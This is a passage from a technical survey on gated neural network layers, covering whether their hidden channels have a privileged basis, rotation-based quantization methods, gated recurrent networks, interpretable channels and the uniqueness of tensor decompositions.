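They compared SwiGLU with a gate proportional to tanh(g)/cosh(g), which peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. This gate changes sign when g does, so a factor of −1 on the gate branch is harmless, unlike in SwiGLU. The trained 30-million-parameter SwiGLU model had a loss of 3.55, which rose by 0.96 when the gate's positive tail was removed and by 0.12 when the tail was only capped. But models trained with the other gate from the start ended within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's loss. These models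 did slightly better than SwiGLU at 9 million parameters and slightly worse at 30 million, in all three pairs of runs at each size. A trained network seems to depend on the shape of the gate it trained with, though training can adapt to a rather different one. It is not clear whether this holds for large models.

### What the weights of gated channels have in common

Gerstner and Schütze also classified every channel of 12 language models using only that channel's weights. The models come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The two Gemma models use GEGLU and the others use SwiGLU.

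Each channel reads from the residual stream through w and v and writes to it along p, so all three vectors lie in the same space. The classification uses their pairwise cosine similarities and treats one as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5.

| Class | Cosine of w and p | Cosine of v and p, ignoring its sign | Typical effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Strengthens the direction that the channel reads |
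| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens the direction of w when the gate input is positive |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Weakens the direction that the channel reads |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens the direction of w when the gate input is positive |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Changes the direction of v by an amount that depends on the linear branch |
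| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Writes to a direction that it does not read |

The symmetries of SwiGLU don't change a channel's class. Positive rescalings don't affect cosines. Multiplying both w and p by −1 leaves the channel's contribution and the cosine of w and p unchanged, but it flips the sign of the cosine of v and p, so the classification ignores that sign.

In a bilinear layer, most of these distinctions would disappear. Multiplying both w and v by −1 would turn conditional enrichment into conditional depletion without changing the function. Swapping w and v would turn either of them into proportional change. The activation function gives these classes a meaning by making an open gate different from a closed one.

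Gerstner and Schütze report that 25% of the channels in Llama-3.2-3B, a model they consider representative, fall into the first five classes. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the channels in these five classes, or at least a fifth of all channels, show conditional enrichment. The remaining 75% of all channels belong to the orthogonal output class. In all 12 models, the median cosine of w and p is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers, where depletion becomes more common.

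A cosine of 0.5 is far beyond chance, since two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The boundary between the classes is still somewhat arbitrary, because many channels in the orthogonal output class also have clearly positive or negative cosines. The channels also don't match the ideal cases exactly. For example, in the large cluster of conditional enrichment channels, the cosine of w and p is clearly below 1, so they write something related to what they read but not identical to it.

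In most channels w and v are nearly at right angles, but they can still respond to the same thing. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet both have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If w and v were both (1, 0), the channel would have large positive values in the whole half-plane to the right of the vertical axis. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has large positive values only in the upper right quarter, so it picks out the direction (1, 1) more precisely. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One of their examples is a channel in OLMo-7B that promotes "well" if both branches indicate that "well" is likely, as it is after "Oh".

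They looked closely at only a few channels, which they chose because they expected them to be easy to interpret. They also haven't tested how a model behaves without these channels. The cosines measure how a channel's output relates to its inputs, but a channel in any of the six classes could still respond to several unrelated features.

### Rotating the hidden layers of a trained image network

The algebra implies that later layers cannot undo a rotation applied before an activation function. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how much this matters for a trained network. Their convolutional network had no gates and correctly classified 92% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

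They multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Then they did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, which fell further as they rotated more layers. The error was similar to that of a network whose first layers had untrained random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer also raised the error considerably, especially when that layer was deep in the network.

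Training can evidently arrive at many different sets of channels that work equally well, even though a random rotation of one of these sets works badly. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, then reordered the channels in one network to match the other's as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match, and except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs.

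### Rotations that make language models cheaper to run

Engineers rotate the hidden vectors of gated language models after the gate, without changing the output. They do this to help with quantization, which saves storage and time by storing numbers with few bits. A common 4-bit scheme allows only the whole numbers from −7 to 7, multiplied by a shared scale. If one channel has a much larger value than the others, it determines the scale and the small values are rounded to zero.

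Rounding the vector (7, 0.4, 0.4, −0.4) with a scale of 1 gives (7, 0, 0, 0), and the rounding error has length 0.69. The entries of a Hadamard matrix all have the same size and differ only in sign. With four channels, the entries are ½ and −½, and multiplying the original vector by one such matrix gives (3.7, 3.7, 3.7, 2.9). The scale is now 3.7/7, or about 0.53, and the length of the rounding error falls to 0.26. Rotating back does not change this length.

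Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, applied such matrices throughout the Llama-2 models. *SpinQuant* (2024) uses a similar arrangement and calls the rotations R1 to R4. Whether a rotation can merge into the weights depends on what lies between the neighbouring matrices:

| Rotated vector | Name | Where the rotation happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | R1 | In the stored weights | RMSNorm without gains allows rotations |
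| Attention values | R2 | In the stored weights | Attention multiplies each value vector by a single number |
| Queries and keys | R3 | At run time | Rotary position encoding comes after the weight matrices |
| Hidden vector of the gated layer | R4 | At run time | The elementwise gate comes after the weight matrices |

For the gated layer, let h be the hidden vector and H the Hadamard matrix. The down-projection, which is the readout P, must receive Hh in place of h. Undoing H afterwards costs nothing, because we can store PHᵀ in place of P:

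(PHᵀ)(Hh) = Ph.

To get Hh without extra computation, we would need to replace W and V with new matrices whose gated product is already Hh. But only monomial changes pass through the gate, and a Hadamard matrix is not monomial because it has no zeros. The model therefore has to compute h and then multiply it by H for every token. A bilinear layer would have the same problem, so the activation function is not the cause here. In an ungated layer, however, the activation function does cause this problem. *QuaRot* applies to ungated layers as well, and *GyRot* (2026) likewise notes that run-time rotations remain necessary in layers with nonlinear operations.

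The gate still works in the original channels, so the success of these methods does not show that the hidden axes are arbitrary. If anything, it suggests that they are not, because rotation helps when large values are concentrated in a few channels, which would be unlikely if the trained vectors had no relation to the axes. Such outliers are not specific to gating, since the residual stream has them too, even though the architecture lets us rotate it.

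Ashkboos and colleagues stored all weights, layer inputs, keys and values in 4 bits. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 6.10 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and from 3.32 to 3.79 for the 70-billion-parameter one. An earlier 4-bit method had a perplexity of 8.87 on the smaller model, even though it kept 256 outlier channels at higher precision. A single Transformer block, including the run-time rotations, processed prompts about twice as fast for the smaller model and up to 3.33 times as fast for the larger one.

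Later methods mostly change the rotations that add no computation at run time. *SpinQuant* learns R1 and R2 by optimisation. With only these two rotations, its models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit layer inputs come within 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points of the original accuracy on reasoning tasks. It adds R4 for 4-bit inputs. *Activation Denoising* (2026) also learns only R1 and R2, and keeps R4 as a fixed random Hadamard matrix.

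### The cost of the rotation before the down-projection

Multiplication by a Hadamard matrix has a fast algorithm, which a learned rotation generally lacks. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) gives timings for the down-projection of Qwen3-4B, which has 9,728 input channels, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. For 2,048 tokens or more, the Hadamard rotation took about a quarter as long as the down-projection's matrix multiplication. A rotation without a fast algorithm took about three times as long as the down-projection. For a single token, the fixed overhead of starting each operation on the card took up most of the time in every case.

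The three matrices of a gated block are the same size, so if all three multiplications run equally fast, an overhead of a quarter of one multiplication is about a twelfth of the block's total. That may explain why *SpinQuant* calls the overhead marginal while *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) calls it non-negligible.

The rotation takes 25% as much time as the down-projection but only about 3% as many operations. For a vector of 2ⁿm channels, where a Hadamard matrix of size m exists, the method of Ashkboos and colleagues uses a number of operations proportional to 2ⁿm(m + n). With 9,728 = 2⁷ × 76 channels, this is roughly 0.8 million operations per token, compared with about 25 million multiplications for the down-projection.

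Dividing d channels into blocks of size b and rotating each block separately makes the number of operations proportional to d log b instead of d log d, according to *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*. In the RTX 3090 measurements, however, the full rotation took about as long as the block rotation from 256 tokens upwards. Blocks also spread outliers less well. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that with blocks of 16 or 32, a large value can spread only over the channels in its own block.

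Leaving out the rotations avoids the extra computation but makes the model less accurate. *SQuAT* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B after further training that let the weights adapt to quantization. Without blockwise Hadamard rotations, perplexity was 0.42 to 1.65 points higher, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 1.9 to 3.8 points lower. Some systems may have to accept this loss, because rotations that do not merge into the weights add delay, and some hardware and software may not support them.

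## Gates in recurrent networks and in attention

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a vector called the state and updates it at every step with the same weights. Gates were common in these networks long before SwiGLU. A recurrent gate multiplies the stored state directly, with no weight matrix in between, so it fixes the state's axes. In a Transformer, the corresponding vector is the residual stream, which we can still rotate.

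### The GRU and the LSTM

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, computes its new state hₜ from the input xₜ and the old state hₜ₋₁. Leaving out the biases, the equations are

zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here σ is the sigmoid, so every gate value lies between 0 and 1. The vector h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new state, and the update gate zₜ sets how far each channel moves towards it. If a channel holds 0.8, with a candidate of −0.4 and an update gate of 0.25, its new value is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The reset gate rₜ determines how much of each old channel goes into the candidate.

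The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a memory cell c as well as the vector h. It computes three sigmoid gates and a tanh candidate gₜ from xₜ and hₜ₋₁, and then

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate fₜ sets the fraction of each memory channel that is kept, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate is added. The output gate oₜ controls how much of the memory appears in hₜ, the vector passed to the rest of the network.

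### Rotating the state of a GRU

Suppose we want another GRU to store Rhₜ, where R is a rotation. Multiplying the update by R gives

Rhₜ = R diag(1 − zₜ) Rᵀ (Rhₜ₋₁) + R diag(zₜ) Rᵀ (Rh̃ₜ).

The first gate matrix is the identity minus the second, so both are elementwise gates exactly when R diag(zₜ) Rᵀ is diagonal. As in a feed-forward layer, comparing entries shows that R can then mix only channels whose gates are always equal. If each pair of channels has different gates for at least one input, R is a signed permutation.

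For example, let R be a rotation by 45 degrees, and let 1 − zₜ be (0.9, 0.1). The rotated matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). If the next input gives (0.1, 0.9), the rows become (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5).

A GRU's candidate also mixes channels, through U₃, but it can't in general supply these off-diagonal entries. One counterexample is a GRU whose candidate is always zero, so that it only forgets, and whose update gate depends only on the input. In any GRU that reproduced its rotated state, a small old value in channel 2 would enter channel 1 multiplied by z₁ur₂, where z₁ and r₂ are that network's gates and u is a fixed entry of its U₃. Both gates are positive, so this factor always has the same sign, but the rotation requires 0.4 for one input and −0.4 for another.

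### The gate without the tanh

A GRU contains two operations that depend on the axes, the gate and the tanh. Simpler networks let us tell their effects apart.

A linear recurrent network has the update hₜ = Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ and the output Phₜ. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace U with MUM⁻¹, W with MW and P with PM⁻¹. The network then stores Mhₜ and its output is unchanged.

The update hₜ = tanh(Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ) has no gate, but we still can't change the basis of its hidden state freely. We can reorder the channels, and we can flip their signs because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Other rescalings fail because tanh always levels off at 1 and −1. LSTMs and GRUs also use tanh, so when their state has a privileged basis, we can't attribute it to the gates alone.

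Balduzzi and Ghifary (2016), in *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a network that has the gate but not the tanh. They call it a T-RNN:

fₜ = σ(Vxₜ + b)

hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ Wxₜ

The gate and the candidate depend only on the current input, so the old state enters only through its product with fₜ. A network that stored Mhₜ would have to multiply its old state by M diag(fₜ) M⁻¹. Comparing entries as before shows that this matrix is diagonal for every gate only if M is monomial. The gate therefore rules out rotations even without tanh. The same is true of a GRU with recurrent matrices but no tanh, because the forgetting example also applies to it.

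| Network | Update | Changes of the state that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ | Any invertible matrix |
| Tanh | tanh(Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ) | Reorderings and sign flips |
| T-RNN | fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ Wxₜ | Reorderings and nonzero rescalings |
| GRU | (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ | Reorderings and sign flips |

Removing the tanh does not seem to harm a network much. In Balduzzi and Ghifary's experiments, strongly typed networks reached a lower training error than classical ones and did about equally well on new data.

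### Constant decay

Now suppose the factors on the old state are fixed at 0.9 for channel 1 and 0.1 for channel 2. The 45-degree rotation again gives the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), but they are now the same for every input, so we can store them as the matrix U of a linear network.

Conversely, Balduzzi and Ghifary point out that a symmetric matrix U can be written as QDQᵀ, where Q is orthogonal and D is diagonal. After a change of coordinates by Qᵀ, each channel decays at its own constant rate, so constant decay in separate channels and symmetric mixing between channels describe the same network. An input-dependent gate gives a different matrix for each input, and a single stored matrix cannot replace them all.

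### Using the same state again and again

In a feed-forward gated layer, W, V and P are separate matrices, and each can absorb its own part of a change of axes. A recurrent network has less freedom because it passes its state from one step to the next and uses the same weights at every step. One change of axes therefore has to work throughout the sequence.

Repetition also affects how easily we can follow a channel over time. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the values of one channel of Wxₜ at the first three steps, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ the gate values of that channel. Starting from zero, the T-RNN's channel ends up at

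(1 − f₃)u₃ + f₃(1 − f₂)u₂ + f₃f₂(1 − f₁)u₁.

No other channel appears in this sum. The channel is a running average of one linear function of the input, with weights that the gates control.

In a linear network, by contrast, the first input arrives at the third step multiplied by U². Each entry of U² combines a whole row of U with a whole column, so the channels mix further at every step. Balduzzi and Ghifary compare adding such terms to adding joules to volts. The comparison is a little unfair, since the sum is well defined. They grant that such networks can perform very well, and their complaint is really that the result is hard to interpret.

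LSTMs and GRUs combine elementwise updates with matrices that mix channels. An LSTM updates its memory cell elementwise, but it computes the gates and candidate from the hidden state h using matrices that mix the channels.

This gives some reason to expect features to line up with channels in a gated recurrent network. Suppose a network has to remember a number p while erasing another number q. If they are in separate channels, the forget gate can keep p and clear q. If the state is (p − q, p + q)/√2 instead, erasing q means changing it to (p, p)/√2. The required factors depend on p and q, so no fixed setting of the forget gate works. The network might still compensate through its recurrent matrices, so the gate only encourages separate channels.

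### State-space models and gated linear attention

Recurrent networks have returned in new forms that avoid the cost of attention over long texts. One is the selective state-space model, such as Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. Each input channel has its own small state vector sₜ, with the update

sₜ = exp(δₜA) sₜ₋₁ + δₜxₜbₜ.

A is a fixed diagonal matrix, xₜ is the channel's value, and the model computes the positive number δₜ and the vector bₜ from the input. It reads the state by taking its dot product with another computed vector, cₜ.

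The decay depends on the input, but within one channel's state it still leaves the axes open, because

R exp(δₜA) Rᵀ = exp(δₜRARᵀ).

RARᵀ is a fixed matrix. If the architecture allowed A to be non-diagonal, we could rotate every channel's state by the same R and let the weights that produce bₜ and cₜ absorb the change. The rotation would have to be the same because all channels share bₜ and cₜ. The diagonal form of A is therefore a choice of coordinates, as constant decay was. But we can't mix the states of different channels, because each channel has its own δₜ. In Mamba-2, the 2024 successor, a head's whole state is multiplied by a single number at each step, so we can rotate within that state without changing A.

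Linear attention keeps a matrix Sₜ as its state. At each step it adds the product of a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ, and it reads the matrix with a query qₜ. A version with a gate αₜ on each key coordinate is

Sₜ = diag(αₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output Sₜᵀqₜ.

Without the gate, we can change the axes of the keys and cancel the change by adjusting the queries. The gate limits these changes to reorderings and rescalings. Because the gate multiplies Sₜ₋₁ only from the left, the axes of the values stay free. If αₜ is one number for the whole matrix, the axes of the keys are free as well.

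These results cover only the updates. Complete layers often contain other elementwise operations. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that recent sequence models often gate the output of the part that mixes information between positions.

### A gate between the value and output matrices

Qiu and colleagues tested such gates in ordinary attention. For each head, let W_V be the matrix that computes the values, W_O the output matrix and sⱼ the attention weight on position j. The head then contributes

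W_O(Σⱼ sⱼW_Vxⱼ) = Σⱼ sⱼ(W_OW_V)xⱼ.

Only the product W_OW_V matters. We can replace W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_OM⁻¹ for any invertible M.

A gate after the attention step multiplies the sum in brackets by σ(Gx), where x is the input at the current position and G is a new matrix. With a separate gate for every coordinate, M has to be monomial. With one gate per head, the gate is a single number, which commutes with M, so M can still be any invertible matrix. In the largest models of Qiu and colleagues, 32 query heads share four sets of values with 128 coordinates each. For each set, M has 16,384 adjustable entries without a gate or with one gate per head, but only 128 adjustable scales with a gate per coordinate.

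This also matters for quantization. *SpinQuant* applies a rotation called R2 to the value vectors, and in ordinary attention this rotation can be merged into the stored weights. That would still be possible if each head had one gate, but with a gate per coordinate, the model would have to compute the rotation at run time.

Qiu and colleagues trained language models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. They also tried a gate that doesn't depend on the input, computed by passing a learned number for each coordinate through a sigmoid.

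| Gate after attention | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on the first token | Allowed changes of the value axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% | Any invertible matrix |
| Fixed, one per coordinate | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% | Any invertible matrix, after merging the gate |
| Input-dependent, one per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% | Any invertible matrix |
| Input-dependent, one per coordinate | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% | Monomial matrices |

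One gate per head gives 88% of the improvement in perplexity that a separate gate for each element gives, with 1.6 million extra parameters instead of 201 million. It also removes most of the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to concentrate their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Even normalising each head's output with RMSNorm, which commutes with rotations once its gains are merged, lowers perplexity to 5.847. So most of the benefit in these models doesn't require fixed axes.

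The results are less clear for a dense model with 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. One gate per head lowered perplexity from 7.421 to 7.370, only about 38% of the improvement from separate gates, which lowered it to 7.288. But one gate per head scored higher on MMLU, with 53.83 against 52.44.

The sigmoid in the fixed gate acts only on learned constants, so after training we can merge the resulting factors into W_O and get an ordinary attention layer that computes exactly the same function. This is hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the gate helps by adding a nonlinearity. If the improvement is not chance, it must come from the gate's effect on training. Something similar may hold for feed-forward layers, since *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage of GLUs mainly to faster optimisation.

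### Recurrent cells with a recognisable meaning

These results don't show what a channel represents. Researchers have looked for interpretable channels in recurrent networks since at least 2015, when Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*) trained models to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. In their LSTMs they found one cell that tracks the length of the current line, and others that respond inside quotation marks or comments, or to code indentation. The quotation cell worked over about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept what they stored.

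Karpathy and colleagues trained tanh networks and GRUs with nearly the same numbers of parameters as their LSTMs, and compared the losses. At the largest size they trained for all three, the best LSTM reached a loss of 1.137 on *War and Peace*, the best GRU 1.138 and the best tanh network 1.239. They could have used the tanh networks as an ungated control, but they showed interpretable cells only for LSTMs, and they gave examples without reporting what share of all cells was interpretable. *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* cautions that pictures of single cells depend entirely on the feature that the chosen cell captures.

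The best-known single channel comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 channels to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one channel classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they fixed that channel at 1 or −1, the model wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively. They compared the model's loss with that of a standard LSTM, which also has gates, so they had no ungated control.

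Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched more systematically in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Their model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". They set each of the model's 1,300 channels to zero in turn. For only two channels did this consistently reduce accuracy to about chance when a noun of the other number stood between the subject and the verb. Without channel 776, accuracy for plural subjects in such sentences fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without channel 988, accuracy for singular subjects fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

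These two channels keep their information through their gates. Another channel, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb. It has unusually strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number channels and unusually strong negative weights to their input gates, so while it is active, both channels keep their old values and the noun in between can't overwrite them. Separate channels are useful for this kind of selective memory.

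But the same LSTM spreads number information over other channels. Removing any one channel did not hurt performance on the simplest sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words. After that, this distributed code switched to the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues repeated the main findings with other random starting weights, but not with an ungated network.

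One study that did include ungated networks found that gates made little difference. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, examined LSTMs, GRUs and tanh networks trained to classify the sentiment of texts. In all three, the state moves along an approximate line, and its position on the line records the sentiment so far. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) notes that positive and negative words push the state along this line, which points in the direction that the readout uses. That direction need not coincide with a channel, so the comparison shows that the mechanism doesn't require gates, but not whether gates bring the line closer to the channel axes. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) also compares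 a tanh network with an LSTM and a GRU. Its comparison is a case study in which one expert looked at visualisations of the networks' responses.

### Codes that do not follow the channels

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) show in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that the same architecture can store the same information in very different ways. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols and repeat them in order. To find where a network stores each symbol, they learned a rotation of its state and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions in the sequence. If the assignment is right, swapping one position's coordinates between the states for two sequences should swap only the symbols at that position.

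This worked every time with 1,024 channels. The update gates of these networks close sharply, at different steps in different channels. Each group of channels therefore keeps what arrived just before its gates closed, so the code in these networks follows the axes.

With 64 channels the method failed completely, although the networks repeated 97% of the sequences correctly. Their gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A toy version of this code stores the vectors a, b and c as

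a + 0.4b + 0.16c.

The network outputs a, the largest term, and subtracts it from the state, which leaves b as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. They could replace a chosen symbol in 87% of cases by changing the state at the scale for that symbol's position.

The onion code also fits the algebra. A gate restricts rotations only where its channels have different values. If all the channels close at the same time, zₜ acts almost like a single number multiplying the whole state, so its effect is nearly the same in any set of axes.

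Besides width, the code a network learned depended on whether it received its own previous output while repeating the sequence. Without that input, the networks stopped using the onion code. At 128 channels, exchanging the coordinates of single symbols then worked in every case, compared with 1% when the networks received their previous output. All these networks were GRUs, so gating alone doesn't determine which code a network learns. Csordás and colleagues did not train ungated networks for comparison.

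### A gated network that plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence for interpretable channels, from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, so each of its 96 channels has a value for every square of the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all the channels by hand and could label 75 of them, 59 of which represent planned paths. For example, a channel may be active on the squares from which the player will later push a box to the right. Erasing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

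They also compared the channels, which are the network's own axes, with linear probes, which can pick out any direction in the state. The probes did no better when used to change the state so that the player would take a different move. For box movements, this succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the channels and 82.5% with the probe. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

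Because the channels have meanings, the weights between them can be interpreted too. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that extend a path by one square in the direction of its channel. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

The network first processes the image with two convolutional layers that have no activation function. Their channels have no privileged basis, so Taufeeque and colleagues merged these layers with the weights that follow before trying to interpret them.

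They found similar channels in four more networks with different random starting weights. But all five networks combine gates with tanh, which fixes the axes of a recurrent state even without a gate. To find out whether the gates help make the channels readable, one would have to label the channels of an ungated tanh network that plays the same game.

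## When the layer's function determines its hidden channels

The proof that only monomial matrices pass through an elementwise product assumes that the two branches can vary independently. In a real layer they can't, because a = Wx and b = Vx come from the same x. With 512 inputs and 2,048 channels, the inputs determine all 4,096 coordinates of the two branches, so most pairs of vectors never occur. If W = V, for example, a always equals b, so the layer never produces the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) that the proof relies on.

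The proof also assumes that the new hidden vector is a matrix times the old one. Two layers can compute the same function even when no such matrix relates their hidden vectors, because only their outputs have to agree, and a readout with fewer outputs than channels discards much of the hidden vector.

Reordering or rescaling the channels of a bilinear layer, or swapping the two branches of a channel, always preserves the function. If no other changes to the weights preserve it, the layer has determined channels. Some weights may allow other changes, and then another training run could have found different channels for the same function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses "parameter identifiability" for the extent to which a network's function determines its weights.

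### A second output stops the rotation

We saw that a layer with the single output x₁² + x₂² can use either the channels x₁² and x₂² or rotated ones such as (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Now add a second output, x₁² − x₂². The original channels still work, with readout weights of 1 and −1. If we give the rotated channels the weights α and β instead, we get

α(x₁ + x₂)²/2 + β(x₁ − x₂)²/2 = ½(α + β)(x₁² + x₂²) + (α − β)x₁x₂.

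Here x₁² and x₂² always have the same coefficient, so no readout can produce the second output, which needs opposite coefficients. Every other angle fails too, except multiples of 90 degrees. After a rotation with cosine c and sine s, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 2cs(α − β), where α and β are the readout weights, and it has to be zero. Unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, this requires α = β, which gives only a multiple of x₁² + x₂². A rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees at most swaps the two channels.

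The difference comes from the readout. With one output, both channels have the same readout weight, so the layer uses only their sum. With two outputs, the first channel has the readout column (1, 1) and the second has (1, −1), so the layer uses both their sum and their difference.

Equal readout columns leave some freedom in any bilinear layer, including layers whose channels are not squares. For every number t,

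x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + tx₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − tx₂),

so two channels that share a readout column can always trade terms. A layer with one output and several channels therefore never has determined channels. Its function determines only the interaction matrix, which we can split up in many ways, for instance into eigenvectors.

### The layer as a sum over channels

To treat larger layers, we write the output as a sum with one term for each channel. If pₖ is column k of the readout and wₖ and vₖ are the rows of W and V for that channel, then

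y = Σₖ pₖ(wₖᵀx)(vₖᵀx).

The weights in this sum form a three-way array

T = Σₖ pₖ ⊗ wₖ ⊗ vₖ,

where the entry of p ⊗ w ⊗ v at position (a, i, j) is pₐwᵢvⱼ. An array that is the product of three vectors in this way has rank one. Writing an array as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible gives its canonical polyadic decomposition, or CP decomposition. It is unique if every other decomposition with the same number of terms has the same terms in a different order.

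For matrices, which are two-way arrays, such a decomposition into more than one term is never unique, because we can replace PW with (PM⁻¹)(MW) for any invertible M. This is the rotational symmetry of a linear layer. A third vector in each term usually removes this freedom.

The best-known uniqueness condition is due to Kruskal. Define the k-rank of a set of vectors as the largest number k such that any k of them are linearly independent. If k_P, k_W and k_V are the k-ranks of the readout columns, the rows of W and the rows of V, then the decomposition into R terms is unique if

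k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2.

In the two-output example all three k-ranks are 2, and 6 ≥ 6. With one output, k_P falls to 1 and the condition fails.

For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 channels, the condition requires the three k-ranks to add up to at least 4,098. Each k-rank is at most 512, so the sum is at most 1,536, which is enough for at most 767 channels. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the layer's function may still determine its channels.

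Other theorems allow more terms by ignoring exceptional weights. A decomposition is generically unique if the weights for which uniqueness fails have measure zero, so that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a unique decomposition with probability 1. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, prove a bound that guarantees generic uniqueness for up to 1,000 terms in a 512 × 512 × 512 array. They also report a much stronger result by Chiantini and Ottaviani, that if the two smallest sides of the array have at least 2ᵅ and 2ᵝ entries, generic uniqueness holds for up to 2ᵅ⁺ᵝ⁻² terms. Since 512 = 2⁹, this gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 terms, 32 times as many as the layer has channels.

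Conditions that we can check on particular weights are harder to extend. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) covers the case in which none of the three matrices has linearly independent columns, which happens when there are more channels than inputs or outputs. One of its conditions uses determinants of square blocks of the weight matrices. With 2,048 channels at width 512, each block would need 1,538 rows, but the matrices have only 512, so this condition can't be used.

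All these results apply directly when the two branches have separate inputs. Sigaud and colleagues survey such networks, which researchers first used to learn how one image relates to another. Feeding the i-th unit vector into one branch and the j-th into the other gives Tₐᵢⱼ for every output a, so the function determines the whole array. For almost all weights, the function also determines the 2,048 channels.

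### One input for both branches

In a bilinear layer both branches read the same x, and we can't test them separately. Let f be the layer's function and eᵢ the i-th unit vector. For i ≠ j, output a of

f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ)

is Tₐᵢⱼ + Tₐⱼᵢ, so we can find the sum of these two entries but not each one. Pearce and colleagues explain this by splitting each matrix wvᵀ into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. An antisymmetric matrix A satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx equals its own negative and must be zero. The function therefore determines only the symmetrised array

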